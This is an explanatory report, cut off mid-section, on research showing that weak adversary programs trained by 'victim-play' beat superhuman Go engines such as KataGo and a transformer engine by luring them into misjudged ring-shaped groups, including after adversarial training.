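# Adversarially trained Go engines and the new adversaries that beat them

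## How a Go engine judges a position

KataGo, an open-source Go program developed by David Wu, is stronger than any human professional in ordinary play. In 2022 researchers trained a much weaker program that beat it nearly every time, mostly by luring it into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports a win rate above 97%. A program built only to beat one particular opponent is called an adversary. Wu and others have since retrained KataGo on the attacks, a defence called adversarial training. This stopped the old adversaries, but in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new ones that won a large share of games against each hardened version they tested.

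The attacks target the engine's estimate of which stones are safe, and understanding them requires knowing a few rules of Go.

### Stones, liberties and eyes

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

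Eight black stones in the middle of the board form a three-by-three square with the centre left empty. The stones are connected, so they are one group, with thirteen liberties (adjacent empty points), twelve around the outside and one in the centre. If White occupies all twelve outside points, the group has one liberty left, which is called being in atari, and White can capture all eight stones by playing in the centre. Most rule sets forbid playing a stone that would have no liberties, but this move is legal because capturing the black stones gives the white stone liberties.

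The empty centre was an eye, a point that a group encloses, and Black would have survived with two eyes. If the square were instead a block three rows deep and five columns wide, with two separate holes in the middle row, White could fill every point around the outside and still not capture it. A white stone in either hole would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because Black would still have the other hole. White would have to fill both at once but can play only one stone per turn. A group with two eyes is therefore alive for the rest of the game. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group or capture the stones around it, even though it may sit on the board until the end. Good players leave dead stones alone because playing more moves there gains nothing.

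Some captures could repeat forever. Black takes one stone, White takes the capturing stone back, and the board looks as it did two moves earlier. The ko rule forbids that immediate recapture. The broader superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. Superko rarely decides a game, but one of the later attacks depends on it.

Play ends when both sides pass in succession. Under area scoring, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points that only their stones enclose. White also receives a few points, called komi, to compensate for moving second; Wang and colleagues used 6.5. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. In the matches between KataGo and its adversaries, an algorithm scored the final board instead, and it removed dead stones only where they lay inside a group that could not die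 even if its owner passed on every turn.

### Policy, value and visits

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search procedure. The network receives the positions of the stones, the recent moves, the rules in force, and some hand-made features such as which moves superko forbids. Its outputs include a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next move, which in effect identifies moves worth considering. The value is a single estimate of who will win from the current position. The network has learned to produce this estimate from very many examples, and it is usually excellent, but it does not prove that a group is alive or dead.

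The network can play without looking ahead by taking each move straight from the policy. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 plays at the level of a weak professional this way. This report calls that network base-victim, where a victim is the engine that an adversary attacks. The rest of KataGo's strength comes from looking ahead.

A Go engine judges a position with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and follows moves that the search has already examined. At every branch, the search chooses a move by combining the average value of the positions found behind it so far with a bonus that is large when the policy favours the move but the search has seldom tried it. It chooses the opponent's moves in the same way, from the opponent's side. When it reaches a position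 not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search uses the new value to update the average of every position along the path. When the budget of steps runs out, the engine generally plays the move that it explored in the most steps.

Suppose the policy gives 70% to a tempting capture and 10% to a quiet defensive move. Most of the early search steps explore the capture, where the first values are 0.9. A few moves deeper, the search finds a reply that captures a large group of the engine's stones, and the values there are about 0.2. This lowers the capture's average value, and later steps shift towards the defensive move. Search can therefore correct a bad first guess, but it uses the same value output, applied to later positions. If the value output is wrong about those positions too, search can't correct the guess until it is deep enough to reach the actual loss of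 the stones.

The number of search steps per move is called the number of visits, and one visit means the network plays with no search. The experiments on attacks and defences mostly use between 1 and 65,536 visits, with a few runs at ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. More visits strengthen ordinary play, with diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues found that each doubling of visits adds roughly the same number of rating points.

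### Learning from games against itself

KataGo's training needs no human games. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself, using search on both sides. From the finished games, the policy learns to imitate the moves that the search settled on, and the value learns to predict which side won. Since the network plays better with search than without it, the policy always has a somewhat stronger player to imitate, and the improved network then makes the next round of search stronger. This method is called self-play, and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero made it famous. Training base-victim took about 57 million such games and, Tseng and colleagues estimate, 21,681 GPU-days of computing, where one GPU-day is a day's work for a single Nvidia V100 chip.

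The network learns from games between two copies of the same player, so positions that neither copy steers into hardly ever appear in its training data. Wu knew this long before the ring attack, and about 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. Early versions misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in the corner, until he added positions from it by hand. That kind of repair works well, but someone has to notice the weakness first.

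### How strong it is in ordinary play

Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. As of May 2024, the highest rating any human had reached on goratings.org was 3877. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, at only 64 visits, KataGo's December 2023 network (dec23-victim) rates 3951 and its May 2024 network (may24-victim) 3967. Both were therefore still superhuman after training on known attack positions. So was v9, the last victim from the team's own nine rounds of attack and defence, with an estimated rating of 5017 at 4,096 visits, about 107 points below base-victim.

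These ratings are less reliable than their four digits suggest. No human plays hundreds of rated games against KataGo at 64 visits, so the estimates start from an older engine, ELF OpenGo, which won all twenty of its games against four top-30 professionals, and reach the KataGo networks through long chains of games between programs. They assume that strength is transitive, meaning that if one program beats another that beats professionals, it must also be stronger than professionals. At 64 visits, dec23-victim leads the human record by 74 points, which means winning about 60% of games, and an error in the chain could erase that lead. Such an error is much less likely to erase the lead of more than 1,100 points at 4,096 visits.

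A match in July 2026 offers a rough outside check. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He won the series 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reported that he resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, although his estimated chance of winning had at one point exceeded 99%. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

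Few people had expected Shin to win the match. He had put his own chances at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026), and The Korea Times reported that some analysts thought a human might need six stones. Still, the handicap was large. Win-rate software put him about 18.5 points ahead before the first move, so KataGo made up roughly 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third, but the games ended before it could make up the rest. Shin said before the match that "it is currently impossible to beat artificial intelligence in an even game", and afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones.

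Shin played strong conventional Go with a two-stone head start, and the match doesn't look like a case of the ring trick either. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves in the second game, which settled a quarter of the board early, and then a well-timed cut through White's central group. In the third game Shin mostly built territory and avoided complicated fights. He also remarked that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind. This makes sense for a self-play engine, because its estimates come from games against an equally strong opponent, so it has little reason to set a trap that only a weaker player would fall into. Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that the best human is within about two or three stones of KataGo and clearly weaker on even terms.

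### Rings, and the difference between average and worst case

A cyclic group is a connected group of stones that forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones. For example, sixteen black stones can form a square five points on a side, enclosing nine points. If three white stones sit in a row across the middle of those points, the square is a cyclic group. The eight-stone square from earlier is not one, because the point it encloses is empty.

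A human player decides whether Black's ring is safe by counting liberties, as for any other group, and its circular shape makes no difference. The three white stones inside the ring have six liberties, all within it, and cannot make an eye because every empty point there also touches a black stone. Black can capture them in at most six moves. The ring has twenty liberties on the outside and shares the six inside. Even if White already holds ten of the outside points, White needs sixteen more moves to capture the ring. Black is far ahead in the race and can play elsewhere for a while, provided he keeps counting as White closes in.

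Real cases involve more stones and several fights around the ring, but the defence is usually just as simple. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against their cyclic attacks virtually 100% of the time by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured, which is easy because the inside stones have few liberties. In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse move by move, KataGo had more than a hundred moves to detect the encirclement, and they think that someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move. Such groups are also rare in normal games, so a program could misjudge them for years without its rating suffering much.

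A Go engine's rating measures its average-case strength, or how well it does against the opponents and positions it usually meets. Its worst-case strength is how well it does against an opponent that searches for its weakest point. Wang and colleagues' adversary beat KataGo at settings no professional could hope to match, even though the adversary played Go poorly and lost to a novice on the research team. There had been decent reasons to expect an engine with high average-case strength to have high worst-case strength too. Go is zero-sum, an attacker can only place legal stones, and in self-play the engine's opponent always plays to win, so training should expose and remove the easy exploits. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's actual training has no such guarantee, but professionals and amateurs had used the program since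 2019 without anyone exploiting the weakness this adversary found, as far as Wang and colleagues know.

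## How an adversary is trained, and the first attack it found

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent only to beat KataGo, which KataGo never faces in self-play. They changed KataGo's own training program, replacing one of the two players with a frozen copy of KataGo and training the other on its games against that copy.

### What the attacker can use

The attacker plays one side of a normal game, where its only moves are placing a stone or passing. It can also run the victim's network on any position and read the output. It cannot read the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or compute gradients, which would show how small changes to the input shift the output. This is usually called gray-box access. The victim stays fixed during the attack, so it does not learn from its losses.

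Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access. For KataGo, the limits on access are self-imposed, since its networks are free to download. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker who used the weights could play as a copy of KataGo and win half the games without any training.

Wang and colleagues also wanted to rule out winning by training a better Go player, which would not count as an attack. They therefore tracked how much computation the adversary used as well as its win rate, and looked for a program that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats. They contrast their set-up with concurrent work by Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo misplay at under 50 visits by adding two chosen moves to the board. That method requires forcing moves on the opponent, and an attacker who could do that would have easier ways to win.

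### The training loop

Wang and colleagues call their method victim-play. The adversary's network is small, with about 1.0 million parameters against base-victim's 46.6 million, and it starts with random weights. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The adversary, searching 600 visits per move, plays games against the frozen victim.
2. The training program saves only the positions where it was the adversary's turn. The policy and the value learn from them as they do in self-play.
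3. The adversary's network trains on a sliding window of recent positions, using each one at most about four times.
4. The updated network plays the next games. Once it wins often enough, the program substitutes a stronger victim.

In self-play, an engine can learn from both sides' moves because it plays both sides. In victim-play, an adversary that also learned from KataGo's moves would learn to play like KataGo, but the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo.

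An adversary is hard to train at first because a random network loses almost every game to a strong one, and it is hard to tell from a long run of losses which moves were better. KataGo's training program helps because it also trains the network to predict other things, such as the opponent's next move and who will own each point at the end. The adversary can learn something about Go from these predictions even in games it loses.

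The other remedy is a curriculum, a series of victims of increasing strength. KataGo's developers publish its networks from throughout its training, so Wang and colleagues could start the adversary against a weak early one. For the ring attack they used eleven networks, all without search, and moved on to the next when the adversary won more than 50% of its games. The eleventh was base-victim. They then gave base-victim 2 visits and doubled the number each time the adversary won 75% of its games, up to 131,072.

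The last stages of training took the most computing, because the victim searched more and so took longer to play each game. The adversary trained on about a million games, under 2% as many as base-victim, but it used much more than 2% as much computing.

### A search that uses the victim's network

Wang and colleagues' Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS) uses the adversary's network to choose the adversary's moves and the victim's network to choose the victim's. Ordinary tree search uses the player's own network for both sides, which makes sense in self-play but would have the adversary plan against an opponent that plays like itself.

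When it is the adversary's turn at a position *x* in the tree, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions searched after the move, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the adversary's policy gives the move. $N(x)$ and $N(c)$ count the positions searched so far after $x$ and after the move, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. This is the usual rule, except that the averages and counts leave out positions where it is the victim's turn, unless the game has ended there. When it is the victim's turn, the search samples a move from the victim's policy.

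Suppose the adversary's search is evaluating a slow encirclement that one accurate reply would ruin, and the victim's policy gives that reply a probability of 3%. An ordinary search would soon find the reply, assume the opponent would play it, and reject the plan. A-MCTS plays the reply in only about 3% of its visits to that position. The other visits lead to good results for the adversary, so the plan's average value stays high and the adversary chooses it.

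The adversary's search models a victim that doesn't search, so it underestimates one that does. Wang and colleagues also tried a recursive version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's simulated turns. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, each simulated reply then takes about 4,096 times as much compute, so they trained with the non-recursive version.

The version that uses less compute sometimes makes the adversary lose. In four of ten losses that the team's Go expert examined, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let the victim save it. In some of these games the cause was the adversary's model of the victim, which predicted no defence, so the adversary delayed the capture. The recursive version found the right move in those positions. More search with the lower-compute version didn't help. Against a victim with 4,096 visits,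 the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits.

### The passing trick

The first adversary this procedure produced won with little fighting. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the area that KataGo controlled. Human players would call those stones dead and remove them, which would leave KataGo far ahead. KataGo passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The scoring algorithm counted the board without removing those stones, so the adversary got points for its corner and KataGo got none for empty areas that still had enemy stones in them.

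This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against base-victim playing without search, after only 20.4 GPU-days of training. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo lost all 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it didn't. After KataGo's last move, its value output always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. It predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network evaluated the same games almost perfectly, so these positions aren't inherently hard for a neural network to evaluate. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's self-play included too few positions like them.

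Some observers objected that KataGo was only being polite, passing as a human would in a game already won. KataGo has optional settings for this, but Wang and colleagues had turned them off, and KataGo had trained on the scoring rules under which it lost. Wu estimated that those rules made up only a few percent of its training, or 10% to 20% if rule sets that differ only in details such as self-capture and ko count as the same. A human referee would also have awarded most of these games to KataGo, so the exploit shows a real error under the rules used but not much about KataGo's understanding of Go.

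The trick also depends on the victim not looking ahead. The adversary's win rate fell to about 15% when base-victim had 8 visits, and the adversary could not win once base-victim had 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues fixed the problem with a hard-coded rule. The patched KataGo can pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory it would keep even if it passed for the rest of the game. The passing adversary lost every game against this version. The patch barely changed KataGo's ordinary strength, as the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one at 2,048 visits.

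The rule created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. If KataGo isn't allowed to pass, it eventually has to play there. Wang and colleagues discovered this when an adversary they had started from an early KataGo network kept setting up such standoffs. The adversary consistently beat the patched version but lost to the unpatched one.

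### The ring attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary from random weights against the patched KataGo. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's online collection of games, the patch was meant to close off the easy win and force a more interesting attack.

Training produced the cyclic attack. At 1 visit the adversary won 1,048 of 1,048 games against the patched victim and 1,000 of 1,000 against the unpatched one. At 4,096 visits it won 1,007 of 1,052 against the patched victim (95.7%) and 973 of 1,000 against the unpatched one (97.3%), so the attack does not depend on the patch. It is also less obvious than simple scripted attacks, such as playing around the edge or mirroring the opponent's moves, which had almost no success against the patched victim.

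A game that the team's Go expert analysed shows how it works. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

- By move 10 the adversary had already played several poor, unconventional moves, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances was above 90%.
- On move 20 the adversary began building a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement this group was dead. Elsewhere it mostly played close to the edge, which let KataGo take control of the centre.
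- On move 74 it started to use the "dead" stones. Over the next hundred or so moves it slowly surrounded Black's stones in the upper left, and Black's stones there came to form a ring around the white group, connected to itself and cut off from Black's other stones. KataGo often left these moves unanswered. The analysts suspect that it was already so strong in that area that ignoring a few moves looked safe.
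- On move 189 KataGo had its last chance. One straightforward move would have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin. KataGo played elsewhere, and from then on it could not prevent the capture.
- The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo was too far behind to recover.

In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses late, often one move before the capture. The network misjudges such rings as safe, and the search does not correct the error in time.

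The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it loses heavily if the trap fails. Of ten sample games at 4,096 visits in *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary trained on boards as small as seven by seven, but it forms the ring, and wins, only on boards of twelve by twelve or larger.

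Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues put the training of base-victim at 21,681 GPU-days, so the adversary used about 10% as much compute. Wang and colleagues give 14% because they divided by a lower bound of 15,881 GPU-days for the victim. They got this bound by scaling up the documented compute for KataGo's earlier training to account for the data used since, assuming the later data took at least as much compute per sample to produce.

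The adversary began training without prior knowledge of rings. After 750 GPU-days, it won 64.6% of games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days, it won 94%. By the later estimate, 1,206 GPU-days is under 6% of the compute used to train the victim.

### An amateur beats the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black, according to *Human games*, a page on the team's website. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The team also ran the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

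The researchers acknowledge one flaw in these tests. The adversary's search needs a model of its opponent, and it modeled humans as base-victim without search, so it planned for replies a human wouldn't make. They doubt a better model would have helped much, because the adversary does poorly even against some other KataGo networks.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the adversary. As in rock, paper, scissors, the players cannot be ranked by a single measure of strength, because a win rate depends on both players. The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting one mistake that KataGo makes and a novice does not. Against a novice, it has to rely on its general play, which is bad.

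Elo ratings rely on the assumption that all players can be ranked on one scale, and this case shows how wrong that assumption can be. Tseng and colleagues' estimates imply a rating of about 5,124 for base-victim at 4,096 visits. Winning 973 of 1,000 games means odds of 36 to 1, or a lead of about 620 points, so the adversary's rating would be about 5,750. The adversary plays like a beginner, but that rating is almost 1,900 points above the highest human rating on record.

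Researchers had some reason to expect such cycles mostly among weak players. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that real games like Go become more transitive as players improve. That may well hold when all the players are trying to play good Go, but the adversary isn't.

### Which adversaries began from random weights

Only two of the adversaries discussed here began from random weights: the passing adversary and the original cyclic one, which Tseng and colleagues call base-adversary. Every adversary that attacked an adversarially trained network in the two papers, including those described as "newly trained", started from a network that had already trained against KataGo.

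This is called a warm start, or fine-tuning. The researchers copy the earlier network's weights and also load its old training games, because the network would overfit if the window contained only a few new games. The two compute columns below differ because a warm start can require little new training even when the total is large.

| Adversary | Starting point | Victim | New training (GPU-days) | Total including the start |
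|---|---|---|---|---|
| passing adversary | random weights | base-victim | 20 | 20 |
| base-adversary | random weights | base-victim | 2,223 | 2,223 |
| may23-adversary | base-adversary | may23-victim, KataGo of May 2023 | 1,155 | 3,378 |
| continuous-adversary | may23-adversary | dec23-victim | 1,098 | 4,476 |
| big-adversary | may23-adversary | may24-victim | 293 | 3,671 |
| gift-adversary | base-adv-early | dec23-victim | 1,697 | 1,861 |
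| a9 | base-adversary, then eight further rounds | v9 | 5,114 over nine rounds | 7,337 |
| atari-adversary | base-adv-early | v9 | 1,237 | 1,401 |
| stall-adversary | base-adversary | v9 | 211 | 2,434 |
| ViT-adversary | base-adversary | ViT-victim, a Go network with a different architecture | 409 | 2,632 |

An adversary that starts from base-adversary already knows how to build and capture rings. If it beats a hardened KataGo, the hardening has failed against an attacker who adapts the old attack, which is a realistic threat because that attack is public. But the win is weaker evidence of how hard it would be to find an attack without that knowledge, and starting from base-adversary makes another ring attack the most likely result.

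Tseng and colleagues therefore started some runs from base-adv-early, a snapshot of base-adversary after 227 million training steps. It was the first snapshot that could beat base-victim at 1 visit. Training to that point covered 42% of the steps but took only 164 GPU-days, about 7% of the total, because the games against searching victims, which need more compute, came later.

The Go expert who reviewed games from about this stage found that the adversary led KataGo into forming one very large group with few liberties. It surrounded this group with single stones that KataGo could capture at any time, and with ko fights over single points. KataGo often lost the whole group by connecting two parts of it, which filled one of the group's last two liberties. KataGo usually needed to look only one move ahead to see the trap, and at this stage the adversary won almost no games against KataGo at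 4,096 visits. By about 270 million training steps, the adversary had mostly switched to rings.

Tseng and colleagues treat a training run that starts from the base-adv-early snapshot as similar to one that starts from random weights, trains against the public KataGo until it can win at 1 visit, and then switches to the hardened network. This seems roughly right, although the snapshot had already captured some large cyclic groups. Most of the large groups it captured were not cyclic.

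Tseng and colleagues also tried starting an adversary from base-victim's own weights, which a gray-box attacker could not do. They stopped the run after its win rate against base-victim stayed flat for 50 million training steps. Other adversaries had shown clear progress well before then. The run might have improved eventually, but it suggests that skill at ordinary Go is a poor starting point for finding this kind of weakness.

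## Why the networks misjudge ring-shaped groups

David Wu thinks the network learns a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe, and that the shortcut fails when the group forms a ring. In a post that the forum user luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, he says that the network roughly starts at any stone and follows the group in every direction, counting liberties and eyes until every path ends. If it finds two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, it treats the group as safe. On a large ring the paths never end, so the network counts the same liberties two, three or four times and can score a group that is about to be captured as very safe.

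Wu offers this as an oversimplified account of what he believes, and he did not derive it from the network's weights. He is more definite about which positions cause trouble. As far as he knows, the problem is specific to groups that wrap back to themselves on a large scale. Long capturing races and ko fights can also be hard for Go programs, but he says neither is the cause here. Small loops, such as stones around an ordinary eye, cause no problem.

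A network would learn such a rule because it nearly always works. Wu estimates that it holds in more than 99.9% of positions in natural games. Even where the count is wrong, the group often lives, partly because of a shape that Go players call the two-headed dragon. An eye is normally false, meaning worthless, if the stones around it form separate strings, because the opponent can attack one string and force the owner to fill the eye to save it. But if the same two strings meet at two such eyes, forming a ring, each string has both points as liberties. The opponent can then fill neither, so both eyes are real. A rule that treats rings as safe is therefore sometimes right for the wrong reason, and training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder rule that handles loops.

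### Counting along a line and round a ring

The following example uses made-up numbers to illustrate Wu's idea. It is not a finding about KataGo's weights.

KataGo's 2022 networks were convolutional. In a convolutional layer, the new values at each board point depend on the old values at that point and its immediate neighbours, so detailed information moves about one point per layer. To judge a long group, such a network mostly has to pass partial results from stone to stone.

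Suppose White has nearly surrounded a row of sixteen connected black stones, leaving three liberties, one each beside the second, seventh and twelfth stones. Each stone has two running totals, one for the liberties to its left and one for the liberties to its right, and both start at zero. At each step, a stone's left total becomes its left neighbour's left total plus that neighbour's own liberties. Its right total is updated in the same way from its right neighbour. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its two totals plus its own liberties.

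The fifth stone has no liberty of its own. After eight steps its left total is 1 and its right total is 2, so its estimate is 3, which is correct. More steps change nothing, because the end stones have no neighbours beyond them.

If the row forms a ring instead, with the sixteenth stone touching the first and the same three liberties, the totals travel around it in both directions and never stop.

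| Steps | Estimate at the fifth stone, row | Estimate at the fifth stone, ring | True number of liberties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 32 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 48 | 3 | 18 | 3 |

After sixteen steps each total has gone once round the ring and counted all three liberties, so the estimate is 6, twice the true number. Each further lap adds 6. If the network treated ten or more liberties as safe, it would correctly judge the row to be in danger but wrongly judge the ring to be safe, although White needs three moves to capture either. Base-victim has 40 blocks. With the standard two convolutional layers per block, the totals could make about five laps of a ring this size.

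A rule that passed on the positions of the liberties instead of their number would get both shapes right. After going round the ring, the list would still contain the same three points. But the network would have to track which of the 361 points it had already counted, to handle a shape that hardly ever occurs in its training games.

If something like this is going on, the network should overrate rings rather than underrate them. This matches the games where KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until just before the capture. Removing a single link from the ring should make the error disappear. Other networks that learned from similar data should make the same mistake, since their training would favor the same shortcut.

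### The same error in other engines

Wu wrote in the same post that a couple of years earlier he had tested two independently trained networks, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and that both also "had tons of trouble with cyclic groups". He had regarded such positions as a known blind spot, comparable to ladders (long zigzag chases across the board). He thought the adversary was the first case of someone automating a program to aim for cyclic positions.

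Tseng and colleagues list five other strong engines on which the cyclic attack works: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. Golaxy and FineArt are commercial programs with unpublished designs, which probably resemble those of the others. All five were trained separately from KataGo, so an accident in KataGo's training cannot explain the error. But the original adversary wins only a small share of games against engines it never trained against, because it learned to exploit behavior specific to KataGo as well as the general weakness.

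The engines more likely misjudge rings for a shared reason than for separate ones. But they all use convolutional networks, learned by self-play, and choose moves with tree search in the style of AlphaZero, so the transfer results can't separate one shared cause from another. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local procedure for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this procedure fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues tested the link to convolution by training an engine without convolution at its core.

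### A transformer engine with the same weakness

A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. Its main operation, called attention, lets each part of the input draw information from every other part within a single layer. Information can therefore pass directly between two stones on opposite sides of a ring, rather than from neighbour to neighbour. If the error comes from passing information step by step, a transformer should be able to avoid it.

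Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs and output layers but replaced its convolutional core with a vision transformer (ViT), a transformer designed for images. The ViT divides the board into two-by-two squares of points and treats each as one unit of input. They trained networks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in turn, starting each larger network on games that the smaller ones had played. None of the training games came from KataGo, so the transformer could not have copied the error from KataGo. The final 16-layer network, ViT-victim, has about 29 million parameters.

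The team estimates that training it efficiently would have taken 563 GPU-days, under 3% of the compute used to train base-victim. The actual run took 1,247 GPU-days because the team ran the network in a slower number format than necessary.

ViT-victim needs a lot of search to be strong enough for a fair test. Its estimated rating is 3863 at 32,768 visits, 14 points below the highest human rating on record, and 3974 at 65,536 visits. To check its strength against people, the team had it play 1,000 ranked games on the KGS Go server with 65,536 visits, and it reached ninth place. Its search was somewhat less efficient in these games because it was split over 64 threads. Strong professionals rarely play on KGS, so the team also paid two professionals for three games.

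ViT-victim beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional who opened with the Flying Dagger, a corner sequence. KataGo learned it from hand-made positions that were not in the transformer's training. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a second game and lost by 4 points, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website. Three games are a small sample, and Li's allowed each side only five minutes plus short overtime periods. Still, the results fit the estimate that the engine plays at about the level of a top professional. They also show that a transformer trained by self-play can develop the same blind spot as KataGo in an ordinary opening.

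ViT-victim also misjudges rings. At 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it should win no games against an engine this strong through ordinary play. In the sampled games, the adversary either won by 86.5 to 130.5 points or lost by more than 260.

The team then fine-tuned the original adversary against ViT-victim for an estimated 409 GPU-days, or 711 as actually run. They started the victim at 1 visit and repeatedly doubled its visits up to 2,048. The resulting ViT-adversary won 78% of games against ViT-victim at 65,536 visits, 32 times the most it had faced in training.

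Even on the efficient estimate, fine-tuning the adversary took about 73% as much compute as training ViT-victim, and the total including the original adversary was more than four times the victim's. This is partly because ViT-victim took little compute to train. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much compute someone would need to attack a fully trained transformer engine, but much better evidence on whether transformers make the error at all.

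In one game on the project page, the adversary starts building in the centre on move 17 and has its inside group in place by move 49. ViT-victim surrounds this group and closes the ring on move 248. On move 255 the victim captures the inside group, which would usually be the right defence. But the adversary plays back into the empty space and forms another inside group. By move 283 nothing can save the ring, and the adversary captures it on move 335. The board is much more crowded than in the original attack, with the victim holding a huge centre and the adversary's stones low along the edges.

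Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, also used a ring to beat the version of ViT-victim that had played the professionals. He had no help from a program during the game and found this the easiest of the attacks he reproduced. In the first 56 moves he set up a loosely surrounded square group of his own, which would become the inside of the ring. He then gradually enclosed the ring that formed around it, while keeping many liberties for his outer groups. ViT-victim would have had to detect the danger long before the capture to fight its way out. It resigned after 244 moves.

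### Vulnerability that grew with strength

To test whether the weakness disappears as an engine improves, the team played the adversaries against saved copies of ViT-victim from throughout its training. The vulnerability appeared early and showed no sign of shrinking. When training moved to a larger network, the loss rate dropped because the new network began with random weights, but it climbed again quickly during pre-training.

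Control-victim, a convolutional network of ten blocks, was trained with broadly the same settings and 121 GPU-days of compute. It was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many parameters, so plain transformers seem less suited to Go for their size. Control-victim also lost often to ViT-adversary. In its last training stage, this adversary had played only against the transformer, so its attack does not depend on a peculiarity of transformers.

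With more training, both networks became stronger but also lost more often to the original adversary. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer. Tseng and colleagues take this as a hint that transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength.

The rise has at least two possible explanations. A weak network may have no reliable rule for judging large groups, and then pick up the flawed shortcut as it gets stronger. Alternatively, the rise may come from how the adversary was trained. It trained mostly against strong KataGo networks and relies on replies that a strong network would make, so a weak network might not play the moves needed to lose in the expected way. In that case, a weak network could be just as bad at judging rings and only harder for this particular adversary to trap. Training a fresh adversary against each saved copy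 would distinguish the two explanations, but it would take considerable compute.

### Changing one stone

The team's most direct test of the ring used a position they built by hand on an 11 by 11 board. Black is winning, but ViT-victim, searching 512 visits, gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% over ten trials. When they swapped one stone so that the group no longer formed a closed ring, ViT-victim gave White 1.7%.

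If the network had trouble with large groups, or with a board size it had seen less often, it should have misjudged both positions. The comparison suggests that the closed loop caused the error, as Wu's account predicts. More search fixed the error here, since at 2,048 visits ViT-victim gave White only 6.5% on the original position. However, this is a single hand-picked pair of positions, and changing a stone always changes more than the shape of one group. A few hundred such pairs, tested on several engines, would be much stronger evidence.

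This test fits the toy example above somewhat awkwardly because the network was a transformer. A transformer doesn't have to pass totals from stone to stone, yet this one misjudged the same shape. It may have learned a similar procedure anyway, because the procedure is simple and fits almost all of the training data. Another possibility is that it learned a different shortcut that also fails on rings. Wu allows for this when he writes that networks of this kind learn "one wrong algorithm or another". Either way, convolution can't be the whole explanation.

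### A network that mixes both designs

Convolution could still contribute to the error. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They combined the two because they think convolution is good at local tactics, while attention can take in the whole board.

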